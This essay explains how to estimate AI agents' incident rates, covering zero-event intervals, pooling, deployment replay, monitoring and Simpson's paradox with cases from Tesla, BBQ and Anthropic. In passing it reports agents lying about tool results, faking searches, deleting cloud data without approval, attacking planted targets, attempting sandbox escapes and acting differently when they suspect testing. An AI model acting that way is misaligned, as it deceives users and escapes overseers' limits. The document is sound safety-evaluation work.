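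Some common ways of calculating uncertainty fail when there are no events. The *bootstrap* estimates how much a result might vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. If the data contain no harmful choices, neither will the new samples, and the interval has zero width. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent* (2026) gives a real example. Its baseline, a random scheduler, had exactly a 1-in-70 chance of success on one kind of task but succeeded in none of 256 runs, which happens by chance about 2.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval for the overall result had zero width. A Wilson interval, which has some width even when the count is zero, reached 1.48% for that kind of task, just enough to include the true rate of 1.43%. The paper discloses that the researchers added the Wilson intervals after seeing the outcomes.

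Adding the upper limits for several clean strata gives too pessimistic a total, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, because it assumes bad luck in every stratum at once. Suppose both strata in the running example have 50 clean tests. Adding the two limits gives 1,200 + 570 = 1,770 incidents per million. But if both propensities were as high as 6%, there would be only about a 0.2% chance of all 100 tests being clean. The highest total that leaves a 5% chance of 100 clean tests is about 1,200, with all of the risk in infrastructure work.

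Upper limits are also poor substitutes for estimates. A stratum with ten clean tests has an upper limit of 26%, so a company that ranked its strata by upper limit could mistake this one for its most dangerous work merely because it had run few tests there. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using upper limits to be conservative can backfire when they enter later calculations. It recommends a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test results with a *prior*, a statement of what was plausible before the tests.

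When no events occur in testing, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, even among priors meant to add as little information as possible. After 50 clean tests, one such prior, which treats every propensity from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives an average propensity of 1.9%, or about 385 incidents per million from infrastructure work. Another, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1.0%, or about 196 incidents. An evaluator with relevant knowledge, such as results for the previous version of the agent, should use it and say so. She should also report the upper limit and the number of tests, so a reader can see how much of the estimate comes from her prior.

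### Borrowing information from other strata

With 120 strata and eight tests in each, most propensity estimates will be little better than guesses. Merging strata brings back the bias that the evaluator was trying to remove. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that combines each stratum's results with those of other strata, giving a stratum's own results more weight the more tests it has.

A *hierarchical model* does this by assuming that the strata's propensities come from a common distribution, and estimating that distribution from all the tests together. For strata defined by several features, the model might be

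log-odds of taking the option = baseline + task effect + user effect + permission effect

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which effects can be added without pushing a probability above 100%. The model treats the ten task effects as draws from one bell curve, whose width it estimates from the data. It treats the user and permission effects the same way. If task types behave similarly, the curve is narrow and the model pulls their estimates close together. The evaluator then multiplies each stratum's estimated propensity by that stratum's share and opportunity rate, and adds the results. Opinion pollsters call this method *multilevel regression and poststratification* and use it to estimate views in places where they interviewed few people.

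Researchers already use such models to evaluate AI. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends one for benchmarks in which some tasks have far fewer questions than others, because it makes the estimates for the smaller tasks less erratic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with five laboratory tasks, compared models that treated the tasks separately with models that partially pooled them, and chose a partially pooled model because it better predicted results left out of the fitting.

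The model assumes that the evaluator has no reason to expect one stratum to be more dangerous than another, apart from the features the model includes. This assumption is often false for agents. Suppose most strata have propensities near 2%, and the model gives this common average as much weight as 100 tests. If the agent takes the harmful option in two of ten infrastructure tests, its observed propensity is 20%, but the pooled estimate is (2 + 2) / (100 + 10), or 3.6%. The stratum's estimated contribution falls from 4,000 incidents per million to about 730. If the agent instead made 100 harmful choices in 500 tests, the observed propensity would still be 20%, but the pooled estimate would be 17%. Pooling therefore lowers the estimate for a dangerous stratum most when that stratum has few tests.

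*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) counts this shrinking of extreme estimates towards the average among the advantages of partial pooling. It usually helps, because extreme results from small samples are often luck, but an incident rate can depend almost entirely on one extreme stratum. Pooling also makes the strata's propensities more alike, which weakens their covariance with opportunity. If the model pulled every stratum to the same propensity, the estimate would be that propensity times the average opportunity rate, and multiplying within strata would make no difference.

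An evaluator can limit this danger by giving the statistical model features that she expects to matter, such as whether the agent can write to a live system. The estimate for infrastructure work would then move towards the estimates for other work with the same access, instead of towards the overall average. She can also run more tests in strata with many opportunities, and report the unpooled estimates alongside the pooled ones. If the two differ widely for one of these strata, that is a reason to test it more. Good overall accuracy is limited reassurance, because the model can predict most strata well and still be wrong about one that contributes heavily to the incident rate. *HSPR* (2026), on estimating benchmark scores for software agents from a few tasks, reports that one existing method had an average error of 0.96 percentage points on one set of tasks and 7.7 on another.

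### Strata with no tests

Some strata will have no tests, perhaps because nobody could build a safe copy of the systems involved. Their propensity could be anything from zero to 100%. If infrastructure work had no tests in the running example, the evaluator would know that routine coding produces 95 incidents per million and that infrastructure work offers 20,000 opportunities. The evaluator could then conclude only that the total is between 95 and 20,095.

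Leaving the untested stratum out of the sum would treat its propensity as zero and give a rate of 95. Using the 1% propensity measured in routine coding would give 295. Both are far below the true rate of 4,095, but a reader who saw only one of them could not tell that it was too low.

A hierarchical model will estimate propensity for an untested stratum, but the estimate comes entirely from the model's assumptions. If nobody in the earlier example had tested vague instructions with broad access, where propensity was 40%, a model that added a user effect to a permission effect would predict only 10% for that stratum. This is the same as for vague instructions with limited access, because broader access made no difference for users with precise instructions. The estimated incident rate would then be 2.6% instead of 8.25%.

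Extrapolating from the worst test results has the same weakness. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among many questions by fitting a line to the ten highest in a small sample and extending it. Their forecasts were often good when the small sample came from the same source as the larger one. Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the tests lack. On toxic prompts from real chatbot users, it was too low for all eleven language models tested. If a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based on the common inputs can correct this error.

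For each untested stratum, the evaluator should report its share of episodes, its opportunity rate, and the range of incidents it could add. If she hasn't measured the opportunity rate, the top of the range is the stratum's whole share of episodes. She should also report how much of the total opportunity her tests cover. Tests of routine coding alone would cover 95% of the episodes but only 32% of the opportunities. If she has evidence for a narrower range, such as results from a similar stratum, she can report that range separately and state the assumption beside it. *The Honest Quorum Problem* treats thin data similarly, reporting the weakest upper limit the evidence can support instead of the risk figure someone hoped to show.

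## Replaying real traffic instead of multiplying averages

An evaluator can also avoid the error without defining any strata. She takes a random sample of real episodes and has the new model redo the work from the same starting point. The share of replays in which the model takes the harmful option is her estimate of the incident rate, so she has no averages to multiply.

In the running example, about 5% of a random sample is infrastructure work. About 40% of those episodes give the agent a chance to delete the database, and it takes 20% of those chances. Each replay produces an incident with probability o × p for that episode. The average of o × p over all episodes is the incident rate, including the effect of covariance, so a million replays would produce about 4,095 incidents. If urgent repairs are more dangerous than scheduled maintenance, the count reflects that too, even if nobody has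 noticed the difference.

### How OpenAI replays conversations

Williams and colleagues call this method *deployment simulation* and tested it on ChatGPT. They picked user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with an older model. For each message, they kept the conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*), deleted the rest, and had the new model write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about what a tool had returned. After release, they ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model to check the forecasts.

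The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out several kinds of traffic, including enterprise accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

The new model writes only one response per conversation, so these rates are per response, not per episode. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Using only one response could matter more for agents, because an agent's earlier steps affect which harmful options it meets later. For example, a persistent new model might search for passwords where its predecessor gave up. A replay that starts after the predecessor's last step measures the new model's propensity at opportunities that the old model's behaviour helped to create.

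### How close the forecasts came

For GPT-5.4, the team revised its method after the model's release but fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. The table shows some of the best and worst results, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
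| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and real rates across 60 forecasts for three releases. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

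Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test suite of real conversations selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. For non-violent wrongdoing, the challenging prompts overstated the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The share of unsafe answers on them fell from 7.7% to zero, but the real rate only fell from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. A forecast fitted to the challenging prompts was 0.7 per 100,000, and the replay forecast was 12.0.

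Replay did about as well overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but had no advantage on the average score that the team had chosen in advance. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. An evaluator most needs to get those cases right but can't tell beforehand which they will be.

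### Two sources of error

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. This could be because people had different conversations with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2, or because the replay software didn't reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs.

Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations:

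forecast / real rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / real rate)

The first ratio on the right changes only the conversations, so it measures the effect of the changed traffic. The second holds the model and the source of the conversations fixed, so it measures the mismatch between the replay and the real environment. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel, which makes the method look more accurate than it is.

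The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users, a problem they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports later results from replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, with a median mismatch of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misrepresenting finished work.

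OpenAI now compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one. If the software distorts both rates by the same factor, the factor cancels in their ratio. In the earlier data on harassment, the replays gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0. Scaling that real rate by the ratio of the replays gives 54.4, much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. But the distortion isn't always the same for both models. For sexual content, the same correction would have lowered the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the real rate of 110.

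Changes to the software also make old forecasts hard to check. OpenAI could not fairly validate its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the pipeline after making them.

### Rates that move within one deployment

Williams and colleagues also tracked the real rates week by week. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. OpenAI adjusted its system prompts and other settings during the deployments, so the variation can't all be due to what users were asking.

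Some of it is probably chance. The sample for GPT-5 had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would turn up once or twice in a typical week, so its measured weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero even if the underlying rate stayed the same.

The forecasts used conversations from the old model's whole deployment, but Williams and colleagues now think the most recent traffic might have been better. The drift also makes it harder to compare two model versions, because a change in the mix of work can look like a change in the model.

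### Replaying agents

An agent's actions change files and databases, so the evaluator can't simply rerun it on the original systems. An unreleased model might delete a database during the test. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 runs of coding agents by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their replies, and read-only access to network services. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

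A simulation can fool a judge and still give the agent opportunities to misbehave at the wrong rate. If real servers often contain a stray administrator's password and the simulated ones seldom include one, the agent will have too few chances to misuse it. It is somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.4, replayed on its own coding traffic, misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. OpenAI later replayed GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast more severe misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of staff use found an increase of similar size.

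The choice of runs can cause a larger error. OpenAI replays only tasks whose files and conversation it can recover. Suppose the evaluator in the running example can rebuild every routine coding episode but only half of the infrastructure episodes, which have the most opportunity. The bias then returns, because infrastructure work makes up 2.6% of her replays instead of 5%. Her estimate is about 2,150 incidents per million, roughly half the true rate.

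OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of the same 54,218 staff coding tasks with two newer models. A monitor flagged severe actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's count is 53% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% if the two counts are treated as independent. In a staged test with a forbidden target planted beside very hard hacking problems, Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. The staged test measures propensity in one extreme situation, while the replay covers the ordinary work of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI warns that outside customers use the agent differently.

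Astra also seemed to suspect it was being tested in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from several models. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags, though this filter would miss any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

### Rare harms, new uses and changed users

Replay counts incidents before release instead of after, so it still has trouble measuring rare harms, the problem that led evaluators to split the rate into opportunity and propensity. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

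Old traffic also can't contain uses that don't exist yet. If a company plans to connect its agent to the billing system next month, no logged episode will show what the agent does there. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give an idea of how much outdated traffic can matter. They replayed public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 with recent models. The forecasts were useful for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work as for the rest.

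People may also give a new model longer tasks or stop checking its work, but a replay contains only what they wrote to the old one. OpenAI paused staff use of a long-running model after a series of incidents, and concluded that an evaluation should match the distribution and length of real runs. A partial remedy is to let some staff use the new model early and replay their episodes as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a replay that mixed runs of GPT-5.4 with runs of a nearly finished GPT-5.5.

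### Choosing between replay and strata, or combining them

Replay needs far more runs than the stratified estimate for the same precision. With 1,000 random replays in the running example, the evaluator would expect four incidents, and her standard error would be about 2,020 per million, half the true rate. If she instead checks 1,000 logged episodes in each stratum and divides 1,000 staged tests optimally among the strata, the standard error is about 324 per million. She would need about 39,000 replays to match that.

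In return, replay spares her the difficult work of recognising harmful options that an agent didn't take and writing realistic scenarios. She may also find misbehaviour she hadn't thought to test for. Williams and colleagues report that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

So replay is better when the harm is fairly common, the logs are complete and people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Strata are better for rare harms and for planned changes in the work, because the evaluator can test a dangerous situation as often as she likes and then weight it by its expected share of the work.

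She can also divide the episodes into strata and replay a sample from each. If she replays 500 infrastructure episodes and 500 routine ones, and weights the two incident rates by 5% and 95%, the standard error falls from 2,020 to about 740. Poorly chosen strata would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it. As long as she picks infrastructure episodes at random, the sample includes urgent repairs in their true proportion, with the opportunities they actually contain.

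Replaying only the episodes in which the harmful option arose also reduces the number of replays needed. In the example, about 1,000 of the 34,000 logged episodes would offer that option. Replaying those 1,000 gives the opportunity-weighted propensity of 13.9%. Multiplying that by the opportunity rate gives the incident rate as precisely as replaying all 34,000 would, because the other episodes can't produce an incident.

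That last step assumes the new model finds no options that the old one missed. In case it does, she can also replay a small random sample of the other episodes and weight them more heavily, so that if she replays one in a hundred, each counts as a hundred. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare harms, which is to oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating.

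For work that doesn't exist yet, she can add an estimate from staged tests to the replayed one. Suppose billing work will make up 2% of episodes and offer a harmful option in 10% of them, and the agent takes that option in 5% of staged tests. That adds 100 incidents per million episodes to the replayed rate for the other 98%. The 2% and 10% are guesses until billing work appears in the logs, so she should report those 100 incidents separately.

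## Before-and-after comparisons that reverse

Suppose the company in the running example retrains its agent to be more careful, and its evaluator estimates the incident rate before and after. She works stratum by stratum, so neither estimate has heterogeneity bias. The estimate after retraining is three times the estimate before, even though the retraining worked.

The retraining cut the agent's propensity by a fifth in both kinds of work, and the opportunity rate in each stayed the same. But over the same months, infrastructure administration grew from 5% of episodes to 20%.

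| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine coding, share of episodes | 95% | 80% |
| Routine coding, propensity | 1% | 0.8% |
| Infrastructure, share of episodes | 5% | 20% |
| Infrastructure, propensity | 20% | 16% |
| Incidents per million episodes | 4,095 | 12,864 |
| Propensity averaged over all opportunities | 13.9% | 14.6% |

Infrastructure and routine episodes each became a fifth less likely to end in a deletion. But an infrastructure episode is still 800 times as likely as a routine one to end in a deletion, and the company now has four times as many infrastructure episodes, so the overall risk rose. This is a *Simpson's reversal*, in which a comparison goes one way in every stratum and the other way in the total.

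Comparing propensities instead of incident rates doesn't avoid the problem, even though the retraining was meant to change propensity. As the last row shows, the opportunity-weighted propensity rises although propensity fell in both kinds of work, because infrastructure work now supplies 91% of the opportunities, up from 68%. This average can therefore mislead when two agents' opportunities come from different mixes of work.

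If infrastructure work had stayed at 5% of episodes, the incident rate after retraining would have been 3,276 per million, a fifth lower than before. An incident rate calculated at a fixed reference mix, here the old mix, is called a *standardized rate*.

A much smaller shift would still have raised the total. With the new propensities, the incident rate exceeds its old value once infrastructure work makes up more than 6.3% of episodes, while the opportunity-weighted propensity does so only above 13.4%. Between those two shares, the incident rate would show a worsening and the opportunity-weighted propensity an improvement.

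A big enough improvement can't be reversed in this way, because an average never exceeds its largest component. If retraining had brought the infrastructure propensity below 13.9%, no change in the mix could have pushed the pooled propensity above its old level. For the incident rate to stay at or below 4,095 whatever the mix, the infrastructure propensity would have to fall further, to about 1%.

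The example also works in reverse, making a worse agent look safer. Suppose infrastructure work starts at 20% of the company's tasks, and the agent's propensities are 0.8% in other work and 16% in infrastructure work. An update raises these to 1% and 20%. At the same time, the company moves most of its server administration to another tool, which cuts infrastructure work to 5%. Incidents fall by 68%, from 12,864 to 4,095 per million, even though the agent takes its opportunities 25% more often in both kinds of work. This case is probably more dangerous in practice, since a falling incident rate gives people little reason to look for a problem.

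### Yule, Simpson and the older cases

According to *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026), Karl Pearson and colleagues first described Simpson's paradox in 1899. George Udny Yule discussed a version of it in 1903, and Edward Simpson wrote the paper that gave it its name in 1951. According to *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025), Simpson regarded it as a statistical effect worth noting, and people began calling it a paradox only in the 1970s.

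Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, distinguish the full reversal from two related effects. In Yule's version, the total shows a difference even though no group does. The company would see this if its retraining had done nothing. The old propensities with the new mix would produce 16,080 incidents per million, almost four times the old rate. In the *amalgamation paradox*, the difference in the total is in the same direction as in the groups, but larger or smaller than in any of them.

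Charpentier gives an example in which Sweden's overall death rate was once higher than Costa Rica's, at 9.29 per thousand against 8.12, although Sweden's rate was lower at every age. Half of Costa Rica's people were under 20 at the time, and Sweden had many more old people.

The best-known example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, doesn't quite meet the strict definition. The six departments that Charpentier tabulates admitted 44.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants, yet women had the higher admission rate in four departments and men in the other two. We can give both sexes the same mix of departments by applying each sex's admission rates to the combined pool of applicants in each department. The overall order then reverses, with rates of 43.0% for women and 38.7% for men.

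These reversals can happen only when the mix of work differs. If two agents do the same mix of work and one has a lower incident rate in every stratum, its overall rate must also be lower.

### Tesla's Autopilot

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly safety figures, which showed its cars travelling much further between crashes when Autopilot was on. Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. For most of the period the figures covered, Tesla recommended it only for freeways, where crashes are less frequent per mile.

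In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) estimated how much of the advantage came from the roads. A study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, had found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles an hour, compared with 30% of the miles people drove themselves. Goodall counted these roads as freeways. In a national study of 3,500 drivers, 28% of miles were on freeways, and crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads.

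Tesla didn't publish its crashes by road type, so Goodall assumed that the ratio of 2.01 also held for Teslas, with and without Autopilot. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If its freeway rate is f, then

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9

which makes f about 22.3, and the rate on other roads about 44.9. At the national mix of roads, the overall rate is 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6. The rate for manual driving hardly changes, because its mix of roads was already close to the national one.

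| Crashes per 100 million miles, first quarter of 2021 | Autopilot | Manual driving with safety features on | Autopilot lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% |
| Adjusted for road type | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% |
| Adjusted for road type and driver age | about 43 | about 55 | 22% |

Over all 11 quarters that Goodall studied, adjustment reduced Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%. Because the average advantage neither vanished nor reversed, this is an amalgamation paradox in Yang and colleagues' terms. The order did reverse in two quarters. In the last quarter of 2019, for example, Autopilot's rate was lower before adjustment (32.6 against 47.6) but higher afterward (52.6 against 48.3).

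Adjusting for age raises Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11%, because Tesla owners are mostly middle-aged or older and have fewer crashes than drivers in general. The same owners drive with and without Autopilot, so both rates rise by the same proportion and the comparison between them doesn't change. The adjustment would matter in a comparison with other makes of car, which Goodall couldn't carry out because Tesla's threshold for counting a crash was unclear.

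That threshold also makes the 10% figure fragile. Goodall took the ratio of 2.01 from severe and police-reportable crashes, judging these closest to Tesla's definition, but the national study gives very different ratios for other kinds of crash. Putting those into the same formula changes the answer:

| Crashes used for the road-type ratio | Other roads compared with freeways | Autopilot's adjusted rate |
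|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployments only | 0.90 | 47% lower |
| Severe | 1.83 | 15% lower |
| Severe and police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 2.01 | 10% lower |
| All, including minor | 3.38 | 30% higher |

The last row is the least relevant, because Tesla counts only crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. The first row seems to fit that definition best, but it depends on only about nine crashes. The advantage disappears at a ratio of about 2.3, not far above the one Goodall used. So the road mix probably explains much of Autopilot's apparent advantage, but we can't tell from these data whether a small advantage remained. Crash counts by road type, which Tesla had or could have collected, would have settled that question.

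Even those counts might not make the comparison fair. Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are riskier moments, so some of the difference between the two modes may persist within a single road type. (Tesla does count a crash against Autopilot if the driver turned it off less than five seconds before.)

### The dispute over Full Self-Driving

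There is a similar argument about Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also drives on city streets. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters review of figures that Tesla presented to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. Researchers told Reuters the figures were misleading. One objection, reported in *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (The News International, 2026), is that Tesla's baseline was the average American vehicle, which is older and has fewer safety features than a Tesla.

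Tesla replies that it mainly compares FSD with manual driving within its own fleet, using the same cars and sensors. That accounts for the age of the cars, but not for drivers' choices about when to use FSD. Drivers could be handling the hardest stretches themselves.

Tesla gives separate American average rates for highways and other roads, but government data contain no comparable breakdown. Tesla therefore splits the national rate in the proportions it sees in its own manually driven cars. Goodall did the reverse, using a national ratio to fill a gap in Tesla's data. Both methods assume that the relative danger of the two kinds of road is the same for Tesla drivers as for American drivers in general.

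The mix of roads is also changing. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in the company's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. The newsletter connects this to a rise in crashes, but if other roads are about twice as dangerous per mile as highways, as Goodall assumed, the shift would raise the overall crash rate by only about 4%.

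Motorhead also reports that crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026 were up 160% on highways, to 536, and up 186% on other roads, to 414. These counts don't show that FSD has become more dangerous on either kind of road, because they cover all of Tesla's driver-assistance systems and can't be turned into rates without the miles driven on each kind of road.

### Losses hidden inside an average

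An overall improvement can also hide a loss in one stratum when the mix stays the same. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models to give less biased answers about gender, then tested them on questions about other characteristics, such as age and religion. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark on social stereotypes. Half were clear, with the answer in the text. The other half were ambiguous, and the only correct response was that the text didn't say.

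Overall accuracy rose for all three models on every characteristic. On ambiguous questions about physical appearance, it fell for all three:

| Model | All appearance questions | Ambiguous | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

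After training, the models were more likely to pick a person, which made their answers more accurate when the text identified the right one but less accurate when it didn't. Llama also did significantly worse on ambiguous questions about disability and sexual orientation. The training and test questions had a similar format, so Paraschou and colleagues can't fully separate what the models learned about bias from what they learned about answering this kind of question.

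Paraschou and colleagues connect their results to Simpson's paradox, but *masking* is a better name for them. Accuracy rose on one kind of question and fell on the other, and the larger change determined the total. In a strict reversal, accuracy would have fallen on both kinds while the total rose. Teng and Lin use "Simpson's paradox" more loosely, for cases where some groups match the total and others don't. But masking and strict reversal call for different checks, so it helps to keep them apart.

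A fixed set of test questions rules out a reversal because the mix of questions can't change. The mix of scored answers did shift slightly for Mistral, which gave some unusable answers before training that weren't scored. The ambiguous share of its scored answers fell from 51.5% to 50.0%, far too little to matter. Neither a fixed set nor a standardized rate prevents masking, so an evaluator can find a masked loss only by looking at the strata separately.

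The reported improvements also depend on BBQ's even split between ambiguous and clear questions, because a different mix can turn masked losses into overall losses. Mistral's accuracy fell by 11.0 percentage points on ambiguous questions and rose by 25.1 on clear ones. Its overall accuracy would have fallen if more than about 70% of the questions had been ambiguous, since 25.1 / (25.1 + 11.0) = 0.70. The threshold is 59% for Llama and 78% for Qwen.

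### When the strata disagree

The same calculation shows when two agents change places in a ranking. In Anthropic's staged replications of its cybersecurity incidents, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 in one scenario and better in another:

| Scenario | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag: severely harmful action | 21% | 39% |
| Sandbox: attempted escape | 56% | 35% |

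Suppose an agent's opportunities all resemble one of these two scenarios, and let s be the share that resemble the first. The two models have the same opportunity-weighted propensity when

21s + 56(1 − s) = 39s + 35(1 − s)

which gives s = 21/39, or about 54%. Below that share, Opus 4.8 has the lower propensity, and above it Opus 4.6 does. A test suite with equal numbers of both scenarios would put Opus 4.8 slightly ahead, by 37.0% to 38.5%. A suite with 60% capture-the-flag scenarios would put Opus 4.6 ahead, by 35.0% to 37.4%.

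The 54% is a share of opportunities, and the corresponding share of episodes can be very different. If a company's security work offers a harmful option in 40% of its episodes and its ordinary software work does so in 2%, security work reaches 54% of the opportunities when it makes up only 5.5% of the episodes. With slightly more security work than that, the company would have fewer incidents with the older model, even though the newer model behaves better on ordinary software work, which makes up more than 90% of the episodes.

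The break-even share is uncertain. If Anthropic ran the sandbox scenario 150 times per model, as it did the other scenario, the 95% interval for that share runs from roughly 35% to 73%. Adding the two scenarios also treats an attempted sandbox escape as equivalent to a severely harmful action. If the severely harmful action is worse, the newer model loses its lead at a lower share.

Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these tests rank its models, because the results depend on details of the automated auditor. It is more confident that Mythos 5 did worst across the replications as a whole. Nobody knows how often such conditions occur in deployment, so nobody can say whether a real customer is above or below 54%.

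Anthropic found a similar disagreement when it gave its models transcripts of the real incidents up to a decisive moment and sampled their next step. Opus 5 always held back when it took over from Mythos 5, but almost never did when it took over from an internal research model. Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time when it took over from the research model. A single average over these transcripts would depend mostly on which incidents happened to occur.

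When strata disagree like this, an evaluator should report them separately and give the break-even share. A customer who knows roughly what work her agent will do can then tell which model is safer for her, even if neither is safer in general.

### When to hold the mix fixed

In the retraining example, the comparisons within strata all go in one direction and the overall comparison goes in the other. Simpson's 1951 paper contains an example showing that the comparisons within strata aren't always right in such cases.

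A baby has been playing with a pack of 52 cards and has dirtied some of them, preferring red cards and court cards (kings, queens and jacks). Among the dirty cards, 8 of the 13 plain cards are red, compared with 4 of the 7 court cards. Among the clean cards, 12 of the 27 plain cards are red, compared with 2 of the 5 court cards. Plain cards are more likely than court cards to be red in both groups. But in the whole pack, half of the plain cards and half of the court cards are red, as in any pack.

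Simpson then kept the numbers and changed the labels. Dirty and clean cards became men and women, plain and court cards became treated and untreated patients, and red cards became survivors. The treatment now appears to help both men and women, yet half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive. The total gives the sensible answer for the cards, but the separate groups give it for the patients. Because the arithmetic is the same in both cases, an analyst can't determine which to use from the table alone.

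The two examples differ in how the groups came about. A patient's sex was fixed before the treatment and may have influenced who received it, which makes it a *confounder*. Which cards got dirty depended on the colours and types that the baby liked. Teng and Lin trace this way of resolving the paradox to Judea Pearl and to Miguel Hernán, David Clayton and Niels Keiding, whose 2011 review describes several causal structures that can produce the same kind of table.

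For the retrained agent, the equivalent question is why infrastructure work grew. Suppose the company was moving to new servers that year and would have had the extra work anyway. The retraining then didn't cause the change in mix, so the evaluator should hold the mix fixed, which gives the fall from 4,095 to 3,276. Otherwise, the evaluator would attribute the effect of the server move to the retraining. Goodall's adjustment has a similar justification, since Autopilot's road mix mainly reflected where Tesla recommended using it.

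Now suppose engineers noticed the agent had become more reliable and started trusting it with the servers. Then the retraining caused the extra infrastructure work, and the extra incidents are part of its effect. A comparison that holds the mix of work fixed would leave them out. Pearl showed that a change that lowers the risk in every group must lower it overall, provided the change doesn't alter the sizes of the groups. Here the retraining does alter them, so it can make the agent safer in every kind of work and still cause more deletions.

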